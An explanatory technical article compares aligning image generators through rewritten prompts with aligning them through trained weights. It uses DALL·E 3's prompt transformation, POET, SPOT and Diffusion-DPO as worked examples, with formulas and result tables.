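# Prompt-Level and Weight-Level Alignment of Image Generators

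## What does it mean to align an image generator through its prompt or through its weights?

An image generator is a model that turns a text prompt, and sometimes input images as well, into a picture. It learns which pictures tend to go with which words from very large collections of images paired with text. This basic training does not reward it for drawing what people like or for keeping to its developer's content rules. Alignment aims to make it do both, and developers can approach this in two ways. In prompt-level alignment, they change the text that the generator receives, usually by having a language model (the rewriter) edit or expand the user's request first, and leave the generator itself unchanged. In weight-level alignment, they train the generator's own parameters, its weights, until it responds differently to the same text.

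The choice between aligning an image generator through its prompt or through its weights affects many images. OpenAI says people make 4 billion images a week with its services, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for an image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT that year, includes the request "A portrait of a veterinarian". The request is a useful example because it leaves nearly everything open, including who the vet is, the vet's age, the room, the lighting and the animal.

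In many current services, a rewriter turns those five words into a refined prompt, which is the final description sent to the generator. For example, it might return "A studio portrait of a Peruvian veterinarian in his sixties, green scrubs, reading glasses pushed up on his forehead, a grey rabbit under one arm, window light from the left, clinic shelves out of focus behind him." The length reflects how generators are trained. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, trained a generator on 800 million images with machine-written captions averaging about 109 words. A five-word request resembles very little of that training text, so the rewriter turns it into a description more like those captions. The team calls this step standard practice in modern systems.

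The text encoder comes next. It is a network that converts the words into vectors, lists of numbers that the picture-making network can compute with. Diffusion models, a very common kind of generator, need this step because they cannot take in text directly. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026), a paper on customizing images, names two familiar encoders: CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and T5, a general text model. Newer generators often use a whole language model instead. Microsoft's Lens uses GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download.

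The encoder and the rewriter are easy to confuse, especially in Lens, where a single copy of GPT-OSS can do both jobs. GPT-OSS produces new words only when it acts as the rewriter. When it acts as the encoder, the generator uses the internal activations from four of GPT-OSS's 24 layers as its description of the prompt.

Then the generator draws. A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, explain it this way: training adds noise to real images step by step until almost nothing else is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the text vectors steering each removal. Roughly speaking, the early steps settle where the vet's head and shoulders go and the late ones settle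 the rabbit's fur. Most such models do this in a compressed space and expand the result to pixels at the end. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, put the whole path on one line:

$$I = D\big(U(z_T \mid E(P))\big)$$

The encoder $E$ turns the prompt $P$ into vectors. The denoiser $U$ uses these vectors to turn the noise $z_T$ into a compressed picture, which the decoder $D$ expands into the image $I$.

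A flow model is closely related to a diffusion model. Its network learns which direction to move any mixture of noise and image so that the noise follows a smooth path to a finished image. Lens is a flow model and generates an image in 20 steps by default.

An autoregressive model works more like a chatbot. It treats the picture as a long sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and predicts each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. A decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o's image generation is autoregressive, whereas DALL·E is a diffusion model.

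An outer filter is a separate classifier that blocks a request or a finished picture without changing either. Services filter both before and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language-model check that refuses some requests before they reach the image system, and a monitor that examines the text and any uploaded images, then the finished picture. A portrait of a vet should pass all of these checks.

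Some systems add a stage of written reasoning or planning before they generate an image, as in the thinking mode OpenAI introduced with *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). This stage makes the rewriter harder to distinguish from the generator, but it does not change the basic notation.

### The distinction in symbols

Diffusion, flow and autoregressive models all do the same thing when seen from outside. Given a text $c$, they draw an image $x$ at random from a probability distribution:

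$$x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the learned parameters between the text and the pixels: encoder, denoiser (or token predictor) and decoder. Prompt-level alignment replaces $c$ with a rewritten prompt $r(c)$ and keeps $\theta$. Weight-level alignment keeps $c$ and replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\theta'$:

$$\text{prompt-level: } x \sim p_\theta(x \mid r(c)) \qquad\qquad \text{weight-level: } x \sim p_{\theta'}(x \mid c)$$

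A rewriter is usually random too, and gives a different refined prompt each time. If $r(c' \mid c)$ is its probability of turning $c$ into $c'$, the user's picture comes from a blend:

$$\sum_{c'} r(c' \mid c)\; p_\theta(x \mid c')$$

A prompt rewriter leaves the generator unchanged, so users can only get pictures that the generator could already draw from some prompt. If no wording gets the generator to hang a stethoscope properly around a neck, a better rewriter will not help. Changing the weights $\theta$ avoids this limit, but it can shift the pictures for every prompt at once, including prompts that were fine before. Developers therefore often penalize drift from a reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this training.

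OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 by default tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and it wanted more variety when the user had not specified whom to draw. Under prompt-level alignment, the rewriter adds a description of a particular person to the prompt, so four requests for a vet yield four refined prompts describing different vets. The generator's weights don't change, and anyone who sends it the original five-word prompt directly still gets the old default. Under weight-level alignment, the developer changes the generator instead, perhaps by training it on preference pairs (two images for one prompt, one marked as better) until the five-word prompt itself produces vets of different ages and backgrounds. The variety then comes from the random noise or token sampling inside the generator rather than from the rewritten prompts.

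Prompt-level alignment can involve training, because a developer can train the rewriter's parameters while the generator stays frozen. *Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for Alibaba's Qwen-Image generators. The rewriter first learns to predict detailed captions of well-designed images from short requests. Then it writes several refined prompts for each request, the frozen generator makes an image from each prompt, and a judge model scores the images side by side. Training on these scores updates only the rewriter. (The paper uses $\theta$ for the rewriter's parameters, which can confuse readers moving between papers.) A rewriter can also be an off-the-shelf language model with a page of instructions and no further training.

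Weight-level alignment doesn't require retraining every weight. A common shortcut is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, to give $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) describes a method called Mass Concept Erasure, which applies LoRA to the layers where the text vectors enter the denoiser, to stop the generator from drawing a given kind of content. Training with that goal is called concept suppression.

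### Pictures people like and pictures that obey a policy

"Alignment" covers two aims: making pictures that people prefer, which are faithful to the request, well lit and free of anatomical errors, and making pictures that comply with the developer's policy, for instance on nudity or real public figures. Lamba and colleagues treat safety as a subset of alignment, which is reasonable for a survey of methods but obscures that the two aims can conflict. The vet example is a mild case. OpenAI's policy was to vary the people shown when a request didn't specify their appearance, and the company conceded in the DALL·E 3 card that automatic rewriting may not match what a particular user wants.

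It is tempting to assume that prompts are for taste and weights are for safety, or the reverse. Developers use both methods for both aims:

- Zhang and colleagues train their rewriter for taste. It would give the vet a coherent light source and a better-balanced frame.
- Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, pursue taste through the weights. They train a related Qwen generator against reward models, networks that score its pictures for aesthetics, match to the text and realistic portraits.
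- DALL·E 3's rewriter carried policy: among other things, it took out the names of public figures. A request for a portrait of a famous television vet would have lost the name.
- Hu and colleagues put policy into the weights, and train part of the generator so that it stops producing nudity.

The two methods can also be combined, as $p_{\theta'}(x \mid r(c))$. *PromptRL* (2026) trains the rewriter and the generator together in one loop. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated system that sorts the generator's failures by cause. The system adds training data when the generator lacks knowledge, applies more reinforcement learning (training against a score) when there has been too little, and improves the rewriter when the generator has the ability but the prompt was poorly put or misread. For example, if a prompt asks for a vet with an axolotl and the generator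 draws a generic lizard however the prompt is worded, the cause is presumably missing knowledge. If a fuller description fixes the axolotl, the rewriter needs improving.

### Border cases

Several techniques are hard to classify as prompt-level or weight-level alignment. We can sort most of them by whether they change the input to the function $p_\theta$ or the function itself.

**Learned prompt vectors** change the input. Jing and colleagues train a short vector $v^*$ and place it in front of the encoded prompt, so that the denoiser receives $[\gamma v^*; E(c)]$. A small classifier sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 according to how harmful the prompt looks, so the vet's portrait should get almost none of the vector. To train the vector, they had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones, then adjusted $v^*$ until the denoiser responded to the vector plus the harmful prompt much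 as it did to the safe rewrite. The vector therefore does roughly the job of a prompt rewriter, with the important drawback that nobody can read it. The method belongs on the prompt side because it leaves the weights unchanged, although Jing and colleagues put it in its own category, separate from model tuning and content moderation.

**A retrained text encoder** changes the function the generator computes, so it counts as weight-level alignment. Hu and colleagues freeze the denoiser and train only the encoder. Training moves the vectors for unsafe prompts far from their original positions and keeps the vectors for safe prompts in place by minimizing $L_u - \lambda L_e$, where $L_u$ measures how far the safe prompts have moved, $L_e$ measures how far the unsafe ones have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The denoiser only receives a different input, as it does with a learned vector,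 but the encoder is also part of the generator, and the same prompt now passes through different parameters. A LoRA is also weight-level, even though a developer can detach it, and so is the optional "Prompt Tuning Transformer" in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which despite its name is a small trainable network inside the model.

**Filtering training data** also counts as weight-level alignment, because it changes the $\theta$ that training produces, without any later correction to the model. The Qwen Team removes sexual and other inappropriate images at the first stage of training, and the Microsoft Lens Team does much the same. Filtering can also affect prompts that have nothing to do with the rule. OpenAI loosened some broad filters for DALL·E 3 because they removed a disproportionate number of images of women, which could affect who appears when a prompt asks for a vet.

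**Outer filters** are neither prompt-level nor weight-level alignment, because they don't alter $c$ or $\theta$. A filter returns only a yes or a no, so it can withhold a bad portrait but can't improve it. A service can therefore show its users very few violative images (images that break the content policy) even if its generator produces many, which matters when interpreting safety figures. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI separates test prompts that led to a safe image from those where the filters intervened and those where a violative image got through, a breakdown that a single success rate would hide.

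**Steering during sampling** fits the scheme least well. When a filter caught a sexually suggestive picture, DALL·E 3 could rerun the same prompt while a classifier steered each denoising step away from such content. This changes the picture without changing the text or the weights. Hu and colleagues classify Safe Latent Diffusion, which also intervenes during denoising, as alignment of the diffusion module, while Jing and colleagues classify it as content moderation. By the definitions above, it is neither prompt-level nor weight-level alignment, nor is it an outer filter.

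### What the comparison turns on

The formulas leave most of the practical questions open. Given the same prompts, which method produces better pictures, and which produces fewer violative ones? A rewriter adds a language-model call to each request, while the cost of training is mostly paid up front. Which is cheaper at billions of images a week, and which lets a developer change a rule within a day? When a developer publishes $\theta$, anyone can run the generator without $r$. How much protection is left then, and does protection inside the weights last any longer? An auditor could read a refined prompt if the developer kept it and shared it. What could the auditor learn from a change to millions of parameters? If a model already reasons from "a portrait of a veterinarian" to a particular vet with a particular rabbit before it draws, does it still need a separate rewriter?

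## How does a rewriter carry a policy?

A content policy is written for people, so before a rewriter can apply it, someone has to specify which words to remove from a request, what to replace them with, and when to leave the request alone. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, from October 2023, is the first case with thorough public documentation. The generator is long out of date, but some of its rewriter's problems recur in newer work.

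### DALL·E 3's three edits

In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. To apply policy, it removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and gave people specific attributes where the user hadn't. The system card includes several before-and-after pairs from testing. In one, a request for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became a request for "a professional basketball player" in the same race, with the words about painting style unchanged. In another, Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician" in the same suit.

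When a rewriter edits a prompt to enforce a policy, the user still gets a picture and may not realize that a rule was applied. Someone who asked for LeBron James and got an anonymous athlete might blame the generator. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, a news article from the launch, calls the arrangement "essentially a stealth moderation system". That seems fair for the edits, although OpenAI also used measures that any user would notice, such as outright refusals.

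OpenAI uses the term "grounding" for adding attributes to the people in a prompt. It tuned ChatGPT's instructions to vary these attributes after an early trial with more than 100,000 requests confirmed that the generator produced little variety in people by default.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it replaced its blanket restriction on public figures with an opt-out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Given one sentence of instructions, a rewriter can strip every famous name, but to apply an opt-out, the system also needs a record of who has opted out.

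### What OpenAI measured and what it released

OpenAI tested two ways of making the edits more reliable. One was to tune the instructions that ChatGPT already had. The other was to add a second rewriter, a separate language model that revised ChatGPT's prompt before the generator received it. The scores were:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
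|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each score is an aggregate accuracy over several sub-tasks that represent what OpenAI calls its idealized behavior. OpenAI warns that the scores are only meaningful in relation to each other. A score of 64.0 depends on which sub-tasks OpenAI chose and how it weighted them, and the card gives neither, so the score can't be read as the percentage of prompts that came out right or of users who got a suitable picture. The table appears in the card's discussion of bias, so it presumably covers descriptions of people but not names and brands. OpenAI's tests for demographic bias also graded the rewritten text, not the finished images. They checked whether the rewriter had changed the right prompts and what mix of race and gender it had used.

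The scores are still useful for comparison. Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points without a second rewriter. Adding a second rewriter added 10.3 to 13.1 points, depending on the model and the instructions. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, scored about the same as GPT-4 with untuned instructions and 1.8 points higher with tuned ones.

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 anyway, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. A second rewriter does make every user wait for another model. The released version scored 3.2 points above the worst configuration, compared with 16.3 points for the best.

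### When an edit changes the request

OpenAI admits in the card that automatic rewriting can change what a prompt means. Its early rewriter often added too much, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. When a test prompt asked for a palace built of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. It had applied the instruction to describe people specifically to a scene that had no people in it.

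A reviewer could catch that mistake by reading the refined prompt. Other mistakes appear only in the picture. OpenAI took a prompt about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park and added the word "Japanese". This changed the man, as intended, but also the blurred scenery behind him. In another test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the generator draw the violinist as Asian too, although the prompt gave no ethnicity for her. Describing him as African didn't affect her in the same way, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the wording.

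Harmless words can also produce forbidden pictures. Some users do this deliberately, by naming innocent things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of the system were prone to this, and OpenAI concluded that checks on the input text were too weak on their own. It can also happen by accident. When a prompt asked for a person enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket, an early version of DALL·E 3 drew a muscular man wearing almost nothing. The Decoder notes that the launch version's image focused on the food instead.

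The picnic prompt contained nothing for a rewriter to remove. OpenAI handled such cases mainly by having DALL·E 3 make a second attempt, steered by a classifier. On prompts designed to provoke the problem, its rate fell to 0.7%.

### Training the rewriter on judged pictures

Anyone who writes a rewriter's instructions by hand has to guess how the generator will react to the new wording. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the rewriter instead. Their method, POET, adjusts the rewriter according to the images its prompts produce, while the generator stays frozen.

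For each user request, the rewriter writes five refined prompts and the generator draws one picture from each. A judge model that can read images then compares the pictures two at a time, in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons for each criterion. The preferred picture gains a point and the other loses one, and a tie changes nothing. POET comes in two versions. The general rewriter uses three criteria: image quality, overall match to the request, and physical details such as the number and position of objects. The aesthetics rewriter adds visual appeal.

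The model judges the overall match by first breaking the request into questions. For "four apples on a table", the questions might be whether there are four apples, whether there is a table, and whether the apples are on it. A refined prompt can score from −24 to +24 under the general rewriter's three criteria.

Training uses only the highest-scoring refined prompt, $c_w$, and the lowest-scoring one, $c_l$. The method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. In the notation used earlier, where $r(c' \mid c)$ is the rewriter's probability of turning $c$ into $c'$, training minimizes

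$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(c_w \mid c)}{r_{\text{ref}}(c_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{r(c_l \mid c)}{r_{\text{ref}}(c_l \mid c)}\right)$$

averaged over requests. Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the rewriter from the start of the round, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the rewriter becomes more likely than its frozen copy to write $c_w$, or less likely to write $c_l$. The constant $\beta$, which is 0.1 here, controls how strongly the loss responds to such shifts. Each round covers 10,000 requests, and the next round starts from the updated rewriter.

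Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues train the rewriter on judged images from the start, because in their early experiments training on example rewrites first made it explore less and overfit to its training prompts. They compare images in pairs because they found scores for single images too noisy to trust.

The refined prompts grew steadily longer during training. The five-word request "city skyline in visual novel" became a 22-word sentence about skyscrapers and bustling streets after one round. After six rounds it was 39 words long and included dusk, neon lights, anime-style characters and dialogue boxes. The judge only compares pictures, so the training doesn't reward length directly, but longer prompts evidently led to pictures that the judge preferred. Some of the additions look a lot like DALL·E 3's over-grounding, though, since the user never mentioned characters.

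Win rates for quality, aesthetics and match to the text rose along with length for six rounds. After that, quality and aesthetics began to fall while match to the text kept improving, and the average dropped. Six rounds of 10,000 requests covered the training set of about 60,000 once, so later rounds reused requests. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting and think more data might extend the gains.

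Their main test used 500 requests from real users. GPT-4o compared each picture with one from DALL·E 3, so 0.500 means parity. These are the win rates for FLUX.1-schnell, a 2024 generator from Black Forest Labs, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the rewriter:

| Rewriter | Image quality | Aesthetics | Match to text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
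| Untrained, given instructions and examples | 0.475 | 0.307 | 0.422 | 0.401 |
| POET, general | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.510 |
| POET, aesthetics | 0.495 | 0.818 | 0.424 | 0.579 |

The untrained rewriter achieved almost nothing here, but it did better on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colors and positions. It raised the score of the related generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.70 to 0.74, and POET raised it to 0.79. Most of POET's gain came from positions, where the score rose from 0.22 to 0.58. FLUX.1-dev could evidently place objects correctly more often than its results with short prompts suggested.

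In POET, the rewriter's policy is whatever the judge rewards. Adding the aesthetics criterion raised the aesthetics win rate from 0.476 to 0.818 but lowered match to the text from 0.561 to 0.424, about the same as with no rewriter. The average still went up, so it is a poor measure of whether users get what they asked for. Chen and colleagues found that the aesthetics rewriter tended to add objects and decoration that distracted from the main subject.

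A trained rewriter can also serve generators it never trained with. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.79 on GenEval with a rewriter trained with FLUX.1-schnell, slightly above the 0.76 it scored with a rewriter trained with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that generators respond to similar wording because they learn from similar captions. A company with several generators might then need only one rewriter for taste. POET's criteria include no content rules, so the experiments don't show whether a rewriter trained to enforce a content ban would transfer as well.

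### Searching for a safer prompt and checking the result

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) rewrites prompts to enforce content rules, without training the rewriter or the generator. It looks for a prompt that is close to the user's request but less likely to produce an image that breaks the rules. It then generates the image and has a second model check it.

Both steps use a risk score between 0 and 1. A model must answer A for safe or B for unsafe, and SPOT takes the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that the model assigns to the two answers. The score is $p_B/(p_A+p_B)$. A threshold $\tau$, set to 0.05 by default, determines what counts as safe enough.

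In the search step, a language model proposes 16 rewrites and scores the risk of each from its text alone. SPOT then picks the candidate $c'$ with the lowest value of

$$J(c') = d(c, c') + 20 \cdot \max\{0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau\}$$

where $\hat{u}(c')$ is the risk score and $d(c,c')$ measures how far the rewrite has moved from the request in meaning. The distance is an angle between two sentence vectors, so it lies between 0 and about 3.14. Suppose one rewrite stays close to the original, at a distance of 0.3, but has a risk score of 0.25. Its total is $0.3 + 20 \times 0.20 = 4.3$. Another has drifted to 1.2 but scores only 0.04, so its total is 1.2 and it wins. With a weight of 20, any candidate under the threshold beats any candidate with a risk above about 0.21, however much of the original meaning it has lost.

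SPOT always includes the user's own prompt among the candidates. If that prompt's risk is below the threshold, its total is zero and no other candidate can score better, so "a portrait of a veterinarian" should go through unchanged. Otherwise, SPOT repeats the search from the best candidate, for up to three steps by default.

The frozen generator then draws one picture from the chosen prompt, and a separate safety model scores it. SPOT accepts the picture if the score is at most $\tau$. If not, the procedure starts again from the original request. SPOT took 1.78 attempts on average, and 96.4% of prompts ended with an accepted picture. For the other 3.6%, SPOT ran out of attempts and returned the last picture even though it had failed the check. A service could easily block those pictures instead, which would make the check work as an outer filter too.

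The policy is a short text that anyone could edit. It requires the rewriter to replace nudity, gore, weapons used against people, horror elements and similar content. Above all, every refined prompt must describe a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even when this overrides the original mood. A request for a mourner at a graveside in the rain breaks no ordinary content rule, but under this policy the rewriter would have to make the scene cheerful. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter turned disguised versions of a request for xenophobic graffiti into prompts for colorful murals, some of them celebrating diversity.

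Lee and colleagues report that SPOT left 97.7% of harmless prompts unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR, another rewriting method that checks its images, and 25.9% for POSI, a rewriter trained to make prompts safer. The prompts came from COCO, a collection of captions for everyday photographs. They are a good test of whether a rewriter alters ordinary requests, but not of how it handles harmless, gloomy ones, where SPOT's cheerfulness rule should do the most damage.

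The safety model is also very strict. It accepts an image only if the content would suit a picture book for toddlers, and it rejects anything too blurred to judge. When Lee and colleagues generated images from 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them, 4.4% passed at the 0.05 threshold. The detectors used for the paper's main results pass about half of such images. Some of SPOT's advantage over retrained generators on those results may therefore come from a stricter policy rather than from how well rewriting enforces it.

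### What SPOT's theorems guarantee

The paper has two theorems, and neither guarantees that SPOT's pictures are safe. The first applies to any intervention, including retraining. Let $u(c)$ be the average risk of the pictures that the original generator draws for prompt $c$, and $u'(c)$ the average after the intervention. Then

$$u'(c) \ge u(c) - \mathrm{TV}(c)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(c)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any set of pictures. If 40% of the pictures for some prompt are violative and the developer wants 5%, the distribution of pictures has to move by at least 0.35. So safety on a risky prompt always costs some change in what the system draws. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can change a great deal and stay just as unsafe.

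Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a rewriter should change only risky prompts, since change is unavoidable on those and pointless on safe ones. A retrained generator could in principle be just as selective, but a rewriter can do this easily by passing safe prompts through unedited.

The second theorem describes an ideal version of SPOT. If every refined prompt belongs to the safe set, meaning that the original generator's average risk on it is at most $\tau$, then the average risk of the whole system is also at most $\tau$. This follows almost directly from the definition. Knowing which prompts belong to the set is harder, since it would take many pictures for every candidate. SPOT instead relies on a language model's reading of the text and then checks a single picture.

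Lee and colleagues state that this check covers one sample and gives no guarantee about the distribution. If a refined prompt produces a violative image 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing on the first image, even with a perfect checker. A service that then drew three more images from the same prompt without checking them would show at least one violative image about two times in three.

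A perfect search for the nearest safe prompt would return its own output unchanged when run a second time. When Lee and colleagues ran SPOT on its own refined prompts, 77.85% stayed the same, which gives a measure of how far SPOT is from this ideal.

### The limit of rewriting

All of these methods control the generator's input, and the generator can still draw something that nobody asked for. If $u(c')$ is the average risk of prompt $c'$, a rewriter that chooses among several refined prompts produces an average risk of

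$$\sum_{c'} r(c' \mid c)\, u(c')$$

which can't be lower than the risk of the safest prompt it might choose. If the best available wording for a picnic still gives a racy picture once in a hundred tries, rewriting alone can't do better than 1%. Going lower takes a different generator or some control over the picture itself.

The same limit applies to taste. Chen and colleagues tried POET on JanusPro, an autoregressive generator that produced the weakest images in their study. Its win rate for image quality was 0.193 without a rewriter and 0.183 with the general rewriter. On GenEval, rewriting lowered JanusPro's score from 0.79 to 0.68. Chen and colleagues suspect that the generator had overfitted to GenEval's usual phrasing, in which case clearer prompts would have hurt by departing from that phrasing.

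An unsafe prompt can also produce a safe picture. OpenAI first trained its classifier for racy images on labels taken from the prompts, assuming that unsafe prompts would give unsafe pictures. Many didn't, and the wrong labels hurt the classifier until OpenAI corrected them by examining the images.

The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures even after the rewriter had removed their names from the prompt. A description like "a famous pop-star" could be enough, because the generator had learned to associate such descriptions with particular people. OpenAI responded by refusing more requests, extending its blocklist and adding a classifier to detect public figures in finished images.

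OpenAI then ran the launch version on 500 prompts from the early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image system, including its output classifier, blocked another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% produced images without one, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of those were due to the rewriter.

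## How does training change what the generator draws?

Training can make a generator draw pictures that no rewritten prompt could produce, but it can also change pictures that were meant to stay the same. Every method in this section therefore trains one part of the system towards a goal and holds another part fixed.

### The denoising error

Most training of diffusion models works by adjusting one quantity. The trainer takes an image $x_0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ at a random strength $t$ to get a noisy version $x_t$, and has the network predict the noise from $x_t$ and the caption $c$. The denoising error measures how far off the prediction is:

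$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Basic training lowers the average of this error over all the captioned images. In a flow model, the network instead predicts the difference between the noise and the image (*CANDOR*, 2026), but training still lowers the average error.

The error also serves as a rough substitute for the probability that a diffusion model will draw a particular picture, which is impractical to calculate because the model could reach that picture along a vast number of denoising paths. If the network removes noise from a picture unusually well when given a certain caption, the model usually assigns similar pictures a high probability for that caption. Lowering the error on a picture therefore makes similar pictures more likely, and raising it makes them less likely.

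### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair might consist of two portraits of a vet. The stethoscope hangs around the neck in the preferred portrait and passes through the collarbone in the rejected one.

In the older way of using such pairs, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a developer first fine-tunes the generator on good examples, then trains a reward model to score preferred pictures above rejected ones, and finally uses reinforcement learning to raise the generator's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which POET used on its rewriter, trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model.

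DPO needs to know how much more likely an output has become since training began. A language model can calculate this for a sentence, but a diffusion model can't do so for a picture. A method called Diffusion-DPO gets around this in two steps, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes. It replaces the loss over whole denoising paths with an upper bound that involves single steps, then approximates the probabilities of those steps with denoising errors. The result is

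$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(L^{+} - L^{+}_{\text{ref}}) - (L^{-} - L^{-}_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $L^{+}$ is the generator's error on the preferred picture and $L^{-}$ is its error on the rejected one. The terms marked "ref" are the frozen reference model's errors on the same noisy pictures. The first difference, $L^{+} - L^{+}_{\text{ref}}$, is the change in error on the preferred picture since training began, so a negative value means improvement. The second difference is the same change for the rejected picture. The square bracket is negative when the error on the preferred picture has fallen relative to the error on the rejected one.

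$\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in POET's loss, and the minus sign before $\beta$ makes the loss shrink as the gap between the two pictures grows. The full formula in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also weights each noise level, but those weights can be folded into $\beta$ here.

The following numbers are illustrative. Both reference errors are 0.100 and $\beta$ is 200.

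| | Error on preferred picture | Error on rejected picture | Bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 0.098 | 0.103 | −0.005 | 0.31 |
| Outcome B | 0.102 | 0.107 | −0.005 | 0.31 |

In both outcomes, the bracket times $-\beta$ is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the negative logarithm of 0.73 is about 0.31. In outcome A, the generator has improved at drawing the vet with the properly hung stethoscope. In outcome B, it has become worse at drawing both vets, but slightly less so for the one people preferred. The loss is the same because it depends only on the gap.

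Diffusion-DPO worked well enough to become a standard method. Lamba and colleagues report that its developers fine-tuned SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, on more than 851,000 human preferences from a dataset called Pick-a-Pic. The fine-tuned model beat the original on visual appeal and on how well its images matched the prompt. Training on preferences labelled by an AI model gave comparable results.

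### When both pictures get worse

Outcome B happens in practice. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the two errors separately during fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss. The gap widened as intended, but both errors rose. With longer training, the pictures became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts.

The cause is that both pictures pass through the same weights. They were drawn for the same prompt and may look very similar, so a change that spoils the rejected picture can easily spoil the preferred one. Write $g_+$ for the gradient of the preferred picture's error, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that error fastest, and $g_-$ for the same thing on the rejected picture. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_+ - \lambda g_-)$, where $\lambda$ sets how hard the step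 pushes against the rejected picture and equals 1 in the standard method. For a small step, the preferred picture's error changes by about

$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_+ \cdot g_-\big)$$

This is zero or negative as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_+\rVert^2}{g_+ \cdot g_-}$$

whenever $g_+ \cdot g_-$ is positive. If it is zero or negative, the push against the rejected picture does the preferred one no harm, and $\lambda$ can stay at 1. For an illustration with only two weights, let $g_+ = (1, 0)$ and $g_- = (2, 1)$. The limit is then 1/2. At the standard setting of 1, the step would raise the error on the picture people liked.

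Fu and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ at every step. Using the gradients of all the weights would be exact but slow, so they use gradients at the network's output, which training calculates anyway. To allow for the approximation, they multiply the limit by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1, and cap $\lambda$ at 1. The correction added about one second to a training step of 183 seconds, whereas the exact version took 314 seconds.

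With the correction, both errors fell, and the preferred picture's error fell more. The table gives average scores from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning, in the second row, trains on example images without rejected ones.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
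| Diffusion-DPO with the correction | 0.62 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction improved DPO a great deal, but only to about the level of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use rejected pictures. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning made results worse, and the correction added little to ordinary DPO. The correction's gains were clearer on Ovis-U1, a newer 3.6-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images. Ordinary DPO raised its score on DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts, from 83.7 to 83.8, and DPO with the correction raised it to 84.8.

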